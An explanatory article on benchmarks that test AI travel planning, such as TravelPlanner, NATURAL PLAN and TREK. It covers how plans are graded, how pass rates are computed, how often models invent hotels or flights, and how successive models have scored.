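# Invented places and broken constraints in AI travel-planning benchmarks

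## How does a benchmark decide whether an AI travel plan works?

An AI travel-planning benchmark is a standard set of trip requests with a program that grades the answers. A language model receives a request, usually for a trip of two to seven days, and writes an itinerary. The program checks the itinerary's flights, hotels, meals and visits against a database and the conditions in the request. On the strictest measure, a plan works only if it passes every check.

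*LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a large language model as a program that learns from large collections of text to predict text. An agent is a language model that can take steps by itself before it answers, such as searching for flights. Each request it sends to an outside program is a tool call. In most of these tests, the tools read from a sandbox, a fixed and closed database of flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, instead of the live internet. Every model therefore gets the same prices and timetables, and other researchers can repeat the test later.

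Researchers had studied automated planning for decades, mostly on tightly restricted problems. In *TravelPlanner*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose travel because it adds several difficulties at once: the choices depend on one another, some requirements go unstated, and the agent has to find the facts before using them. For example, a cheaper train may arrive too late for a museum visit, and moving the visit to the next day may put lunch on the wrong side of the city and add a taxi fare. People can still do the task with the right tools and enough time. Trained annotators took about 12 minutes per plan.

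Trip planning also suits automatic marking, because ordinary code can check whether a hotel appears in the database or whether the costs stay under the budget. A marker cannot simply compare a plan with a model answer, since two good itineraries for the same weekend may have nothing in common. According to the project page for TravelPlanner, a benchmark from the OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, a request has no single correct answer, so scripts assess each plan instead.

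### From request to score

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a complete sample plan. Three people travel from Hefei to Nanjing and back over two days, with a birthday dinner on the first evening.

To create a request in this benchmark, software picks a departure city, a destination and a date. It adds personal conditions, such as a flight after 7:00 or the highest-rated restaurant nearby, and then adds obstacles to the database, such as a sight that closes on the planned day. It adjusts the remaining records so that there is exactly one best solution. A language model rewrites the list of conditions as a conversational message, and human reviewers confirm that the message is clear and the task can be solved. The agent receives only the message, and the scoring program uses the original list.

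The agent then searches using nine tools, with a limit of 400 tool calls per task. A train query returns train numbers, times, prices and remaining seats. An attraction query returns opening hours, the ticket price and the recommended length of a visit. Some facts take several calls. For example, to find out how long a taxi takes from the station to the hotel, the agent must look up the coordinates of both places and then request the route between them.

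Next it writes the itinerary, minute by minute. In the Nanjing example, train G7798 leaves Hefei at 06:19 and arrives at 07:14. The plan allows half an hour to leave the station and 12 minutes for a 31-yuan taxi ride. On the second morning, the party waits from 08:37 until the Nanjing Museum opens at 09:00. The plan ends with a budget totalling 2,923 yuan: 613 for transport, 882 for two hotel rooms, 1,338 for meals and 90 for tickets.

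A second language model, Qwen-Plus, converts this text into a fixed format that a program can read. Ordinary code then runs 21 checks under eight headings. For the Nanjing plan, it looks up the hotel in the database, compares the museum visit with the opening hours, checks the schedule for overlaps and verifies the total cost. Further code checks whether the plan meets the personal conditions in the request.

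The conversion is a weak point because if the converting model drops a dinner, the plan fails for a mistake that the planning model did not make. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo for the same job, and Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TREK* that the resulting score depends on that step. Their own agents submit the plan as structured data through a dedicated tool, and no language model takes part in the marking. This removes one source of error but moves the test away from the prose itinerary that a traveller would read.

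A low score would mean little if nobody could pass, so Xie and colleagues paid 20 graduate students to write plans that met every condition, until each of their 1,225 requests had at least one. Qi and colleagues supply a reference answer that earns a perfect score for each of their 800 tasks, including those where the right answer is to refuse.

### Which conditions the checks cover

Benchmarks sort their conditions, or constraints, under various names. Four kinds matter for understanding the results.

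A **hard constraint** is a condition that a plan must meet to count as correct, usually one the user stated. In one case from Xie and colleagues, three people traveling from Daytona Beach to Atlanta asked for lodging that accepts children under ten, and the agent chose a home that bars them. Gao and Wu also count opening hours and travel times as hard constraints, as opposed to soft preferences such as an interest in museums.

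A **commonsense constraint** is an unstated condition that any workable trip must meet. One agent broke such a constraint by putting a traveller on an 08:20 flight from Houston to Tulsa and then scheduling a museum, a park and lunch in Houston for the same day.

A **hidden constraint** is one that the agent can discover only by looking it up. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a flight with two tickets left for a party of four. The agent could not learn of the shortage from the request or from general knowledge about travel.

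A **whole-trip constraint** depends on all the choices in a plan together. Total cost is the clearest example. If the three visitors to Nanjing had set a limit of 2,900 yuan, their plan would have been 23 yuan over, and checking each item separately would not have revealed the problem.

These kinds of constraint overlap. A budget is usually both a hard constraint and a whole-trip constraint. A minimum stay is harder to classify. Xie and colleagues list it under common sense, but an agent can find it only in the accommodation record and check it only by counting nights. The plan booked the Atlanta home for two nights when it required three, so a single booking broke both a stated condition and an unstated one.

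### What counts as an invented place

An invented entity, which papers call a hallucination, is a place, flight, hotel or other item in a plan that matches no record in the reference data. In one TravelPlanner case, an agent looking for flights from Syracuse to Georgia searched under the wrong year, found nothing, and then wrote a plan that used a flight numbered "F1234567".

A benchmark checks a travel plan against its reference data and may count a real place as invented if it is missing from that data. TREK's synthetic database has no record of Hagia Sophia, so when an agent added it to a trip to Istanbul, the scorer counted it as invented. This rule suits a closed test better than it suits planning a real holiday.

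Other mistakes can look much the same to a traveller but should be counted separately. A plan may describe a real hotel wrongly, put it in the wrong city, or send people to a real museum when it is closed. Qi and colleagues explain in detail how they treat each case.

| Error in the plan | Example | Treatment in TREK |
|---|---|---|
| No matching record | A hotel name that the database lacks | Fails the truthfulness check |
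| Real item, wrong description | A room price of 100 written as 150 | Not an invention; the budget check uses the database price |
| Real place, wrong city | A Paris hotel listed under London | Fails the truthfulness check, because name and city must match together |
| Real place, wrong time | A museum visit after closing | Fails the opening-hours check |

The rule for flights is stricter. The flight number, origin, destination and times must all match the database, so a real flight listed at the wrong time also fails the truthfulness check. A single unmatched item of any kind fails the whole plan. Qi and colleagues considered a proportional score but rejected it because one fabricated hotel in a long itinerary would lower the score by only a few per cent.

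Other benchmarks classify errors differently. The sandbox check that Xie and colleagues use requires all information in the plan to come from the database, and a separate check tests whether each activity is in that day's city. In DeepPlanning, Zhang and colleagues use the term "fact displacement" for cases where an agent retrieves a correct fact and then misstates it, such as giving a price of 100 yuan as 150. They class this as a failure to handle information. Two published hallucination rates may therefore count different errors, so a comparison between them needs to include the definitions.

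### Two ways to count success

Suppose that *P* is the set of plans under test and *C<sub>p</sub>* is the set of checks that apply to plan *p*. The per-check pass rate pools all the checks from all the plans:

$$
\text{Per-check pass rate} = \frac{\text{checks passed, summed over all plans in } P}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}
$$

The whole-plan pass rate gives a plan credit only if it passes everything:

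$$
\text{Whole-plan pass rate} = \frac{\text{number of plans in } P \text{ that pass every check in } C_p}{|P|}
$$

Both formulas come from TravelPlanner, and researchers still use them. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), for example, adopts them unchanged. Researchers call the first the micro pass rate. The second has several names. Zhang and colleagues call it case accuracy, and Qi and colleagues call it a task-perfect rate. TravelPlanner calls it a "macro" rate when it covers the commonsense or the hard constraints separately, and the "final pass rate" when it covers both together. An agent that never delivers a plan counts as a failure.

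Qi and colleagues let the request alone determine *C<sub>p</sub>*, the set of checks that apply. If the set depended on what the agent wrote, an agent could improve its score by leaving things out, since a plan with no museum visits cannot violate opening hours. Qi and colleagues also count a visit without a stated time as a violation.

The per-check and whole-plan pass rates can differ widely. If ten plans get eight checks each and every plan fails exactly one, 70 of the 80 checks pass. The per-check rate is then 87.5%, but the whole-plan rate is zero. If the same ten failures fall in only two plans, eight in one and two in the other, the per-check rate is still 87.5%, but eight of the ten plans are fully correct. The per-check rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how many usable plans a model produces.

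Small error rates also compound. TravelPlanner lists thirteen constraints, eight commonsense and five hard, although a given request brings only some of the hard ones into play. Suppose that all thirteen apply, that a model passes each one 95% of the time, and that the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a plan passes everything is

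$$
0.95^{13} \approx 0.51
$$

or about 51%. With 21 such checks, the number DeepPlanning applies for common sense, it falls to 34%. To get nine plans in ten fully right across thirteen checks, the model would need to pass each check about 99.2% of the time.

In real plans, failures on different checks are not independent. Suppose plans pass each of thirteen checks 95% of the time. If no plan failed more than one check, only 35% of plans would pass all thirteen. If the same plans failed every check, 95% would pass them all. The true figure can be anywhere between, depending on how often failures occur in the same plan.

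Failures are likely to cluster, partly because one missing search can cause several. Xie and colleagues found that agents which had not gathered enough information either made details up or left them out, which lowers the scores for both invention and completeness. Errors also spread through a schedule. Zhang and colleagues stress that time, location and budget are tightly coupled, so a small change in one can cause failures later in the plan. A late arrival can shorten a visit, push lunch past the restaurant's closing time and require a taxi that breaks the budget. Fixing one failure can also cause another, as when a cheaper hotel brings the total within budget but is too far from the next morning's train.

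In 2024, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all the necessary information in advance, without tool calls, and reported how often its plans passed each check. Their figures allow a rough test of whether failures tend to occur in the same plans. Nine checks applied to the 348 easiest test requests, where the budget was the only hard constraint. Pass rates ranged from 37.4% for both budget and minimum stay to 100% for not repeating an attraction. If the checks were independent, the product of these rates would be the share of plans that passed all nine, which is 4.9%, or about 17 plans. The actual share was 8.0%, or 28 plans. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that wide, so failures in this test did tend to occur in the same plans.

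Checks also differ in how strongly they correlate with overall success. In *RETAIL* (2025), another travel benchmark, the correlation with whether the whole plan passed was 0.495 for the time intervals between activities and 0.432 for the validity of the places. It was 0.003 for coverage of the requested cities, because most plans already covered them. Better city coverage would have raised the per-check pass rate slightly and left the number of correct plans almost unchanged.

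## What did the first tests find in 2024?

Two benchmarks published in 2024 measured how well language models could plan a trip, and the best models of the time failed most of the tasks in both. TravelPlanner required an agent to find its own facts and write a full itinerary. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) supplied the facts and set a narrower puzzle about the order in which to visit cities. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the 2024 scores are useful mainly as a baseline for later progress.

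### TravelPlanner's trips and records

Xie and colleagues divided their 1,225 requests into 45 for training, 180 for validation (trial runs during development) and 1,000 for the final test. Three-day trips go to one city, five-day trips to two and seven-day trips to three. Requests for the longer trips include only a state, so the agent has to choose the cities and how to travel between them.

Easy requests involve one traveller and a budget. Medium requests involve two to eight people and add a condition on cuisine, room type or house rules. Hard requests have three conditions, which can also include a ban on flying or driving. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reprints a hard request in which two people want to travel from Albuquerque to three Texas cities over seven days, with a $5,000 budget, rooms that allow smoking,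 no shared rooms and no flights.

Six search tools cover cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. They read from nearly four million records, but 3.8 million of these are flights between March 1 and April 1, 2022, and only 5,064 are places to stay.

Many of the records are only partly real. Xie and colleagues took restaurant and accommodation names from public datasets and assigned them to cities at random. One sample itinerary therefore puts guests in Charlotte, North Carolina, in a "Refurbished Room in Bushwick", although Bushwick is in Brooklyn. They calculated each air fare by multiplying the distance by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5. These changes kept models from answering from memory, since a real Charlotte hotel would probably count as invented.

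Two of the eight commonsense constraints are the sandbox and city checks. The other six cover missing information, unreasonable routes, repeated restaurants, repeated attractions, conflicting transport and minimum stays. The five hard constraints are budget, house rules, room type, cuisine and transport. Some of these rules are stricter than most travellers would be. For example, a plan fails if it includes breakfast at the same café twice.

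The budgets were strict too. Xie and colleagues first set them by rules of thumb, then reset each one using the cost of a human-made plan for the same request, because too many plans would have passed with generous budgets. An agent therefore could not succeed just by choosing reasonable-looking options.

### GPT-4-Turbo's results

In the main test, an agent had up to 30 steps to search and save what it found in a notebook. A planning step then wrote the itinerary from the notebook alone. GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's strongest model in the test, delivered a plan for 93.1% of the 1,000 test requests, but its whole-plan pass rate was 0.6%. The six plans that passed were for four easy requests, one medium and one hard. The other four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mixtral and Mistral 7B) produced no correct plans.

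In the easier version of the test, which supplied the records in advance, GPT-4-Turbo passed 4.4% of the requests, or 44 plans, and Gemini Pro passed 2.1%. Searching was a large part of the difficulty, but more than 95% of the plans failed even when no searching was needed. The easier version also took the destination cities from the human-made plan, so the supplied records were not the only reason for the improvement.

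The next table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo's plans passed three of the checks in these 2024 tests, along with the whole-plan pass rate.

| Check | Agent searched: easy | Medium | Hard | Records supplied: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the sandbox | 37.4% | 31.2% | 33.9% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| Within budget | 10.1% | 8.4% | 4.4% | 37.4% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Minimum nights | 46.8% | 46.2% | 51.1% | 37.4% | 28.8% | 30.1% |
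| Whole plan | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

Supplying the records more than doubled the share of plans that passed the sandbox check, but roughly a quarter of plans still contained something that did not match the data the model was given. Staying within budget was harder. When the agent did its own searching, only about 8% of all plans met the budget, so no more than that share could have passed every check.

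Oddly, minimum-stay results got worse when the model had better information. This may be because an invented hotel has no minimum stay on record, so a plan that includes one can't break the rule. If so, some plans in the search version passed by accident.

Xie and colleagues also wrote a simple "greedy" program that chose the cheapest transport, restaurant and accommodation and picked attractions at random. It produced no fully correct plans either. However, 31.8% of its test plans met every hard constraint (the conditions users had stated), compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo with the records supplied and 5.5% when GPT-4-Turbo had to search. GPT-4-Turbo wrote more sensible itineraries. None of the program's plans met all the commonsense constraints, presumably because it kept choosing the same cheapest restaurant.

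Prompting techniques that had helped with other tasks made little difference. With the records supplied, GPT-3.5-Turbo passed 0.6% of test requests with a plain prompt, and between 0.4% and 0.7% with three more elaborate methods. One of these, Reflexion, has the model review its failed attempts before trying again. On the 180 validation requests, Reflexion raised the share of GPT-4-Turbo's plans that met every hard constraint from 22.2% to 40.0%. But the model also delivered fewer plans, and the share meeting every commonsense constraint fell from 17.2% to 6.1%. Its whole-plan pass rate dropped from 4.4% to 3.3%.

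### Why the plans failed

The clearest cause was that agents gathered too little information. A seven-day trip through three cities involves four journeys: one out, two between cities and one home. The reference for these trips has 4.0 flight searches and 4.0 driving-distance searches, while GPT-4-Turbo's notebook held an average of 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Even if every saved result covered a different journey, about half the journeys had no transport data. The gap was smaller for accommodation, at 2.5 saved searches compared with 3.0 in the reference.

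Xie and colleagues counted notebook entries, so their figures leave out any search whose result the agent did not save. Unsaved results could not affect the finished plan, because the planning step could see only the notebook.

Agents also repeated actions that had already failed. Invalid actions made up 37.3% of GPT-4-Turbo's tool-use errors, and repetitive loops another 6.0%. These failures often began with a wrong date, as in the search for flights from Syracuse, and some agents then repeated the query instead of questioning the date. The test stopped a run after three failed attempts in a row, which is one reason some requests never got a plan.

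The agent also made errors when it had the right data. In one case, it had the records for both directions of a trip but gave the outbound and return flights the same flight number. The return flight in the plan then matched nothing in the database and counted as invented. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model lost track of details in a long input, a problem other researchers had already described.

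In another case, the agent wrote that it had to keep costs down, but then picked items seemingly at random, including expensive ones. This helps explain why Reflexion was disappointing, since a correct diagnosis is of little use if the agent ignores it when making its next choice. The evidence for these last two causes is weaker than for the missing searches, because it comes from individual cases and Xie and colleagues did not count how often each error occurred.

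### The city puzzles in NATURAL PLAN

TravelPlanner tests several abilities together, which makes it hard to tell where a failure began. The trip task in NATURAL PLAN leaves out most of them. The model receives a list of cities, the number of days to spend in each, some fixed dates and the available direct flights, and has to work out the order of the visits. It does not search or choose hotels and restaurants. Zheng and colleagues added enough conditions to leave only one correct answer.

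The simplest example has three cities and 14 days. The traveller wants to spend seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest, and has to meet a friend in Bucharest between day 10 and day 14. Direct flights connect London with each of the other two cities, but not Reykjavik with Bucharest. London therefore has to come second, and Bucharest has to come last because of the meeting.

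The three stays add up to 16 days, two more than the trip allows. The answer works only if each travel day counts as a day in both cities, with Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10 and Bucharest on days 10 to 14. The puzzle does not include this rule.

*Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) includes a longer example with six cities, 18 days and ten direct connections. Fixed events place Tallinn on days 1 to 4, Bucharest on days 6 to 10 and Dublin on days 10 to 14. That leaves two days each for Prague and Budapest around days 4 to 6, and five days for Split at the end. Tallinn has no direct flight to Budapest, so Prague must come before Budapest. The route is therefore Tallinn, Prague, Budapest, Bucharest, Dublin and Split. A person can solve this by hand in a few minutes by starting with the fixed dates. Trying every order would take much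 longer, since six cities can be arranged in 720 ways and ten cities in more than 3.6 million.

Zheng and colleagues generated 1,600 of these puzzles, each with three to ten cities. They showed each model five solved examples and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference plan exactly. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8%, GPT-4-Turbo 31.1%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 25.6% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 7.3%. GPT-4o, which was newer than GPT-4-Turbo, solved 3.7%, often because it ignored the flight connections or the fixed dates. Accuracy fell as the number of cities rose, and with ten cities all five models scored below 5%.

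Every model had all the facts, so missing information cannot explain these failures. The test isolates the ability to combine conditions that depend on one another. The results support the conclusion from the easier version of TravelPlanner that better searching alone would not have fixed the 2024 plans.

Errors compound with each added city, as they do across TravelPlanner's checks, so the fall in the solve rate from three-city to ten-city puzzles does not necessarily mean that the models became worse at each decision. A model that placed each city correctly 75% of the time, with independent errors, would solve 42% of three-city puzzles and 6% of ten-city puzzles.

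Zheng and colleagues also asked the models to check their answers and fix any mistakes. Accuracy fell for every model, and fell more for GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro than for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The stronger models may have been too confident when changing answers that were already right.

More solved examples helped some models. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 2.7% with one example to 39.9% with 800, while GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash did best with 20 and then declined. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024) saw the same split between the models in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*. Gemini 1.5 Pro's very low score with one example suggests that part of the difficulty was learning the puzzle's conventions, such as the double-counted travel day, rather than finding a valid route.

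### How later models have scored

Researchers have since run newer models on both benchmarks without special training, solvers or outside checkers. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues at LinkedIn, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on TravelPlanner with searching required. It changed the set-up slightly, adding a calculator and removing the notebook so that search results stayed in the model's view. Wu and colleagues tested more recent Chinese models and allowed up to 100 tool calls. For the city puzzles, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and since revised) compared models from OpenAI and Google on 50 problems, with three runs each.

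| Model | Test | Whole-plan pass rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | TravelPlanner, 1,000 test requests | 11.3% | Zhu and colleagues, September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | TravelPlanner, 1,000 test requests | 21.2% | Zhu and colleagues, September 2025 |
| Qwen3-32B | TravelPlanner, 1,000 test requests | 0.6% | Zhu and colleagues, September 2025 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | TravelPlanner, 1,000 test requests | 11.8% | Wu and colleagues, March 2026 |
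| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | TravelPlanner, 180 validation requests | 21.1% | Wu and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Qwen3-32B | NATURAL PLAN trips | 11.3% | Zhu and colleagues, September 2025 |
| GPT-5-mini | NATURAL PLAN trips, 50 problems | 2.0% | La Malfa and colleagues, since December 2025 |
| GPT-5.4 | NATURAL PLAN trips, 50 problems | 5.3% | La Malfa and colleagues, since December 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | NATURAL PLAN trips, 50 problems | 98.4% | La Malfa and colleagues, since December 2025 |

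The best of these scores on TravelPlanner is about 35 times GPT-4-Turbo's 0.6%, but nearly four plans in five still failed, and for different reasons. When GPT-4-Turbo searched, only 5.5% of its plans met all the hard constraints, compared with 71.1% of GPT-5's. But only 23.4% of GPT-5's plans met all the commonsense constraints, and about nine in ten of those passed overall. By September 2025, a leading model could usually meet the conditions the user had stated, and most of its failures came from breaking unstated ones.

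Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 repeated restaurants, revisited cities, left out the journey home, booked fewer nights than a hotel required, skipped meals and sometimes invented hotels. An invented hotel or a missing return journey would matter far more to a traveller than a second dinner at the same restaurant.

An agent can learn these unstated rules through training. Wu and colleagues showed a 7-billion-parameter model successful plans, then trained it on about a thousand similar requests, and its pass rate on the test set rose from 0.1% to 62.8%. Zhu and colleagues reached 56.9% with a trained model, and *HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) reached 52.65% with a trained team of agents. These small models are much weaker than GPT-5 in general, so some of GPT-5's shortfall probably comes from not knowing this test's rules. But instructions alone did not close the gap. Wu and colleagues'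 prompt told agents to respect minimum stays, include three meals on each full day and invent nothing, and Kimi-K2.5 still passed only 11.8%.

The results for the city puzzles are harder to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash solved almost all of them without help, so the poor scores of 2024 did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. La Malfa and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as saturated, meaning so easy that it can't distinguish between the best models. Yet GPT-5.4 scored only 5.3% on the same task, but solved more than 80% of the benchmark's problems about meetings and calendars.

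A general weakness in planning would not produce such an uneven result. The marking may have contributed, because GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer matched the reference, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that language models can be unreliable judges. GPT-5.4 may also have misread the puzzles, for instance by not counting travel days twice. Misreading would fit its score of only 3.3% when it translated the puzzles into formal code for a solver. A solver is a conventional program that searches for a valid plan, and it cannot correct a misunderstanding already in the code.

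## How often do models invent places, flights and hotels, and why?

A whole-plan pass rate does not show whether a plan failed because of an invented hotel or because it used the same café twice. TREK, which Qi and colleagues published in the summer of 2026, scores invention separately. The best model in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, invented very little, perhaps nothing. Some weaker models invented something in up to one plan in five. In 2024, by comparison, only about a third of GPT-4-Turbo's plans passed TravelPlanner's sandbox check when the model did its own searching.

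### TREK's database and instructions

Scripts generated TREK's 212,530 records, which consist of 107,195 flights, 39,396 hotels, 55,814 attractions and 10,125 rental cars. The 375 cities and their airports are real, but everything a traveller could book is fictional.

Of the 800 requests, 533 have a solution and 267 provably have none. Each agent could make up to 15 calls to search the database and submit its answer. It could also take notes and look up travel times, which didn't count toward the limit.

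The unusually firm instructions told the agent to treat the database as complete and correct, to use only names the tools had returned, and never to make up a flight number, hotel, time or price. The agent could also look up a hotel or attraction by name to confirm it existed. These conditions make invention easy to avoid, so the results show how well a model can do with good data and clear rules.

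Qi and colleagues ran 15 models once each. GPT-5.6 was the only leading closed model (one whose developer does not release the weights). Anthropic's Claude models were unavailable in their location, and they tested no Gemini model. They therefore suggest reading GPT-5.6's score as a lower bound on what the best models could do.

### How many plans contained inventions

The table gives the 2026 results for eight of the 15 models. The first, third and fourth columns of figures are published scores, and the second is an estimate explained below.

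| Model | Solvable tasks that passed the truthfulness check | Delivered plans with an unmatched item (estimate) | Impossible tasks correctly refused | Whole-plan pass rate, solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 94.9% | 0% | 97.0% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.6% | 1% | 91.0% | 4.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 92.9% | 1% | 93.6% | 17.1% |
| Grok-4.3 | 76.2% | 8% | 86.9% | 7.5% |
| Nova-Pro | 72.2% | 14% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
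| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.5% | 17% | 74.5% | 3.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 65.3% | 21% | 61.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 60.0% | 10% | 23.2% | 0.4% |

In the published truthfulness scores, GPT-5.6 failed on 5.1% of tasks and Qwen3-Next-80B on 40.0%, percentages that fit only a total of 533 tasks. These failures appear to include missing plans as well as plans with invented details, so the rates may overstate how often the models invented something.

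GPT-5.6 failed the truthfulness check on 27 solvable tasks, and it wrongly refused or submitted nothing for the same number. Each of the other 14 models has at least as many truthfulness failures as missing plans, as expected if a missing plan fails the check automatically. If so, GPT-5.6 may have invented nothing in the 506 plans it delivered.

The same calculation changes the order of the lowest-ranked models. Qwen3-Next-80B has the worst published score, with 213 failures, but it produced no plan for 179 of those tasks. Llama-4-Maverick failed 185 tasks and produced no plan for only 94 of them, so about 21% of the plans it delivered contained something that matched no record. Even this figure may overstate invention, because Qi and colleagues report that Llama-4-Maverick and Nova-Pro sometimes submitted malformed plans, and the check also fails real items listed with the wrong time or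 city.

### Refusing an impossible trip

The truthfulness scores leave out the 267 impossible tasks, where invention seems most likely. In 89 of them, the traveller insists on a hotel, attraction or type of car that the database lacks. Another 89 require a direct flight that does not exist, such as one from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France in Martinique. In the last 89, the budget is below the lowest possible cost. An agent scores on these tasks only if it refuses and names the right cause.

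GPT-5.6 did this for 259 of the 267 tasks, and Qwen3-Next-80B for 62. The scores do not distinguish agents that made up a missing hotel from those that gave the wrong reason or never answered.

The high scores are partly due to the instructions, which listed the three acceptable reasons for refusing and warned that a hotel missing from search results might still exist, because each search returned only the top matches. An agent that found no flight was therefore allowed to refuse instead of making one up. Qi and colleagues did not run the same models without the option to refuse, so its effect on invention is unknown.

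### Why plans without inventions still failed

A plan can fail even if every entry in it is real. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost the same truthfulness score, but their whole-plan pass rates were 46.2% and 4.9%.

GPT-5.6 had its highest failure rate on what Qi and colleagues call implicit needs. The agent is told who is travelling, for example "elderly travelers" or "with pets", and has to infer which facilities they need and book accordingly. GPT-5.6 failed this check on 53.7% of the tasks where it applied. Its next-highest failure rates were 13.3% for travel times and 12.8% for including every requested item and covering the whole trip.

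The check uses fixed lists. A family with children needs a hotel with at least one of several facilities, such as baby cots or stroller storage. In each city they also need an attraction with family restrooms or nursing rooms, and any rental car must have child seats or child locks. Luxury travellers need a five-star hotel that also has a spa, gym, bar or premium bedding. The plan passes only if it meets the needs of every type of traveller in every city.

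A trip through three cities for travellers of three types can require 18 separate matches for hotels and attractions alone, so here too a small error rate per match adds up to a larger chance of an error somewhere in the plan.

Some of the lists are open to question. The one for business travellers, for example, requires attractions to have high-speed Wi-Fi, which many would not miss on a museum visit. Qi and colleagues based the types of traveller on surveys and other research, but they chose the facilities themselves and acknowledge that no survey supports the exact lists. The agents could see each hotel's amenities but not the lists. Part of the 53.7% therefore reflects differences between the models' and the researchers' criteria for a suitable booking. Other failures would matter a great deal, such as booking a wheelchair user into a hotel without an accessible entrance. The published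 results do not show how many failures were of each kind.

Even so, this check accounts for much of the gap between GPT-5.6 and a perfect score. The model met all the stated and unstated conditions on 270 of the 533 solvable tasks, and 246 of those plans also passed every other check. It failed the budget check on about 28 tasks and had 27 missing plans, so it may have overspent only once.

Travel time separated the other models most clearly. Between two events on the same day, a plan must leave at least

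$$
t_{\min}(d) = \min\left(\max(45,\ 15 + d),\ 180 + \frac{60d}{700}\right)
$$

minutes, where *d* is the distance in kilometres. The first part assumes ground travel at 60 km/h plus 15 minutes, with a minimum of 45 minutes. The second assumes a flight at 700 km/h plus three hours for airports, and becomes faster beyond about 180 km. Two museums 100 km apart need a gap of 115 minutes. Two museums on the same square need 45, so a plan that allows a sensible ten-minute walk would fail.

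Failure rates on this check ranged from 13.3% for GPT-5.6 to 93.8% for Qwen3-Next-80B. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed it on 85.4% of tasks, which explains most of its low whole-plan score. The agents could freely look up the exact minimum for any journey, and on average they did so in 54.6% of tasks. Qwen3-Next-80B used the lookup in 95.6% of tasks and still had the worst result, evidently because the agent also had to build the day around the number it found.

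Using more computation did not reliably help either. Amazon's Nova-2-Lite used 324,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per task and passed 2.6% of solvable tasks, while GPT-5.6 used about 46,000 tokens per task. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a version built for longer reasoning, passed 6.6%, while the newer Kimi-K2.5 passed 17.1%. The two Kimi models also differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot show that longer reasoning hurt performance.

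### Answering from memory

A language model can write a convincing hotel name whether or not the hotel exists, so the simplest way for it to invent a place is to skip the search and name one from memory. Nova-Pro did this in TREK's Istanbul plan when it added Hagia Sophia, after booking the hotels correctly from the database. The harm to a real traveller depends on how accurate the model's memory is.

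*Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested that memory directly by giving 20 models multiple-choice questions about real cities, without search tools. One question asks whether "Silver Spoon Cafe", "Haidian Library" or neither is a point of interest in Beijing. The correct answers came from two large map databases, OpenStreetMap and Foursquare. Another language model made up the false names, and the researchers removed any that turned out to exist.

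For Beijing, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered only 50.3% of all questions correctly, compared with 35.5% for random guessing. On the questions about whether places exist, it scored 47.7%, compared with 41.0% for guessing, and GPT-4o did slightly worse than guessing. On the same questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 58.0% for New York, 47.7% for London and 44.7% for Beijing. Models also did worse in regions that get less coverage than these major cities.

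The models rejected real places more often than they accepted made-up ones. Wang and colleagues count both errors as hallucinations and conclude that the main problem is missing knowledge. Only accepting a made-up place would put a nonexistent one in an itinerary, so their overall error rate overstates the risk for travel plans. The questions also cover minor places that few visitors would ask about, whereas a model writing freely can stick to famous sights. Relying on a model's memory is probably riskiest for small hotels, restaurants and less-visited towns.

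Training can improve this kind of memory, although it can't cover later changes, such as a hotel closing. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had scored below random guessing for Beijing. After Wang and colleagues trained it, its performance rose by more than 29.6%, to about the level of the second-best model.

Agents can rely on memory even when they have search tools. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with about 80,600 real places in 24 Chinese cities. The agent must infer what the user likes from a short request and an average of 39.8 past clicks, favourites and bookings. The researchers checked 180 runs by hand and found five recurring errors, one of which was including places that were not in the database. They attribute this error to agents using memorised or incorrect knowledge instead of retrieving places.

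Cheng and colleagues do not report how many of the 180 runs contained an invented place. GPT-4.1 passed every check on only 0.5% of their hardest tasks, but that figure is a poor measure of invention because the plan also had to match the user's inferred tastes. Checking by hand, they also found that the record of a single run often exceeded 20,000 tokens and that models struggled to pick out what mattered from so much text. This difficulty could lead an agent to forget a name it had already found, although the researchers treat it as a separate error.

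### When the facts are on ordinary web pages

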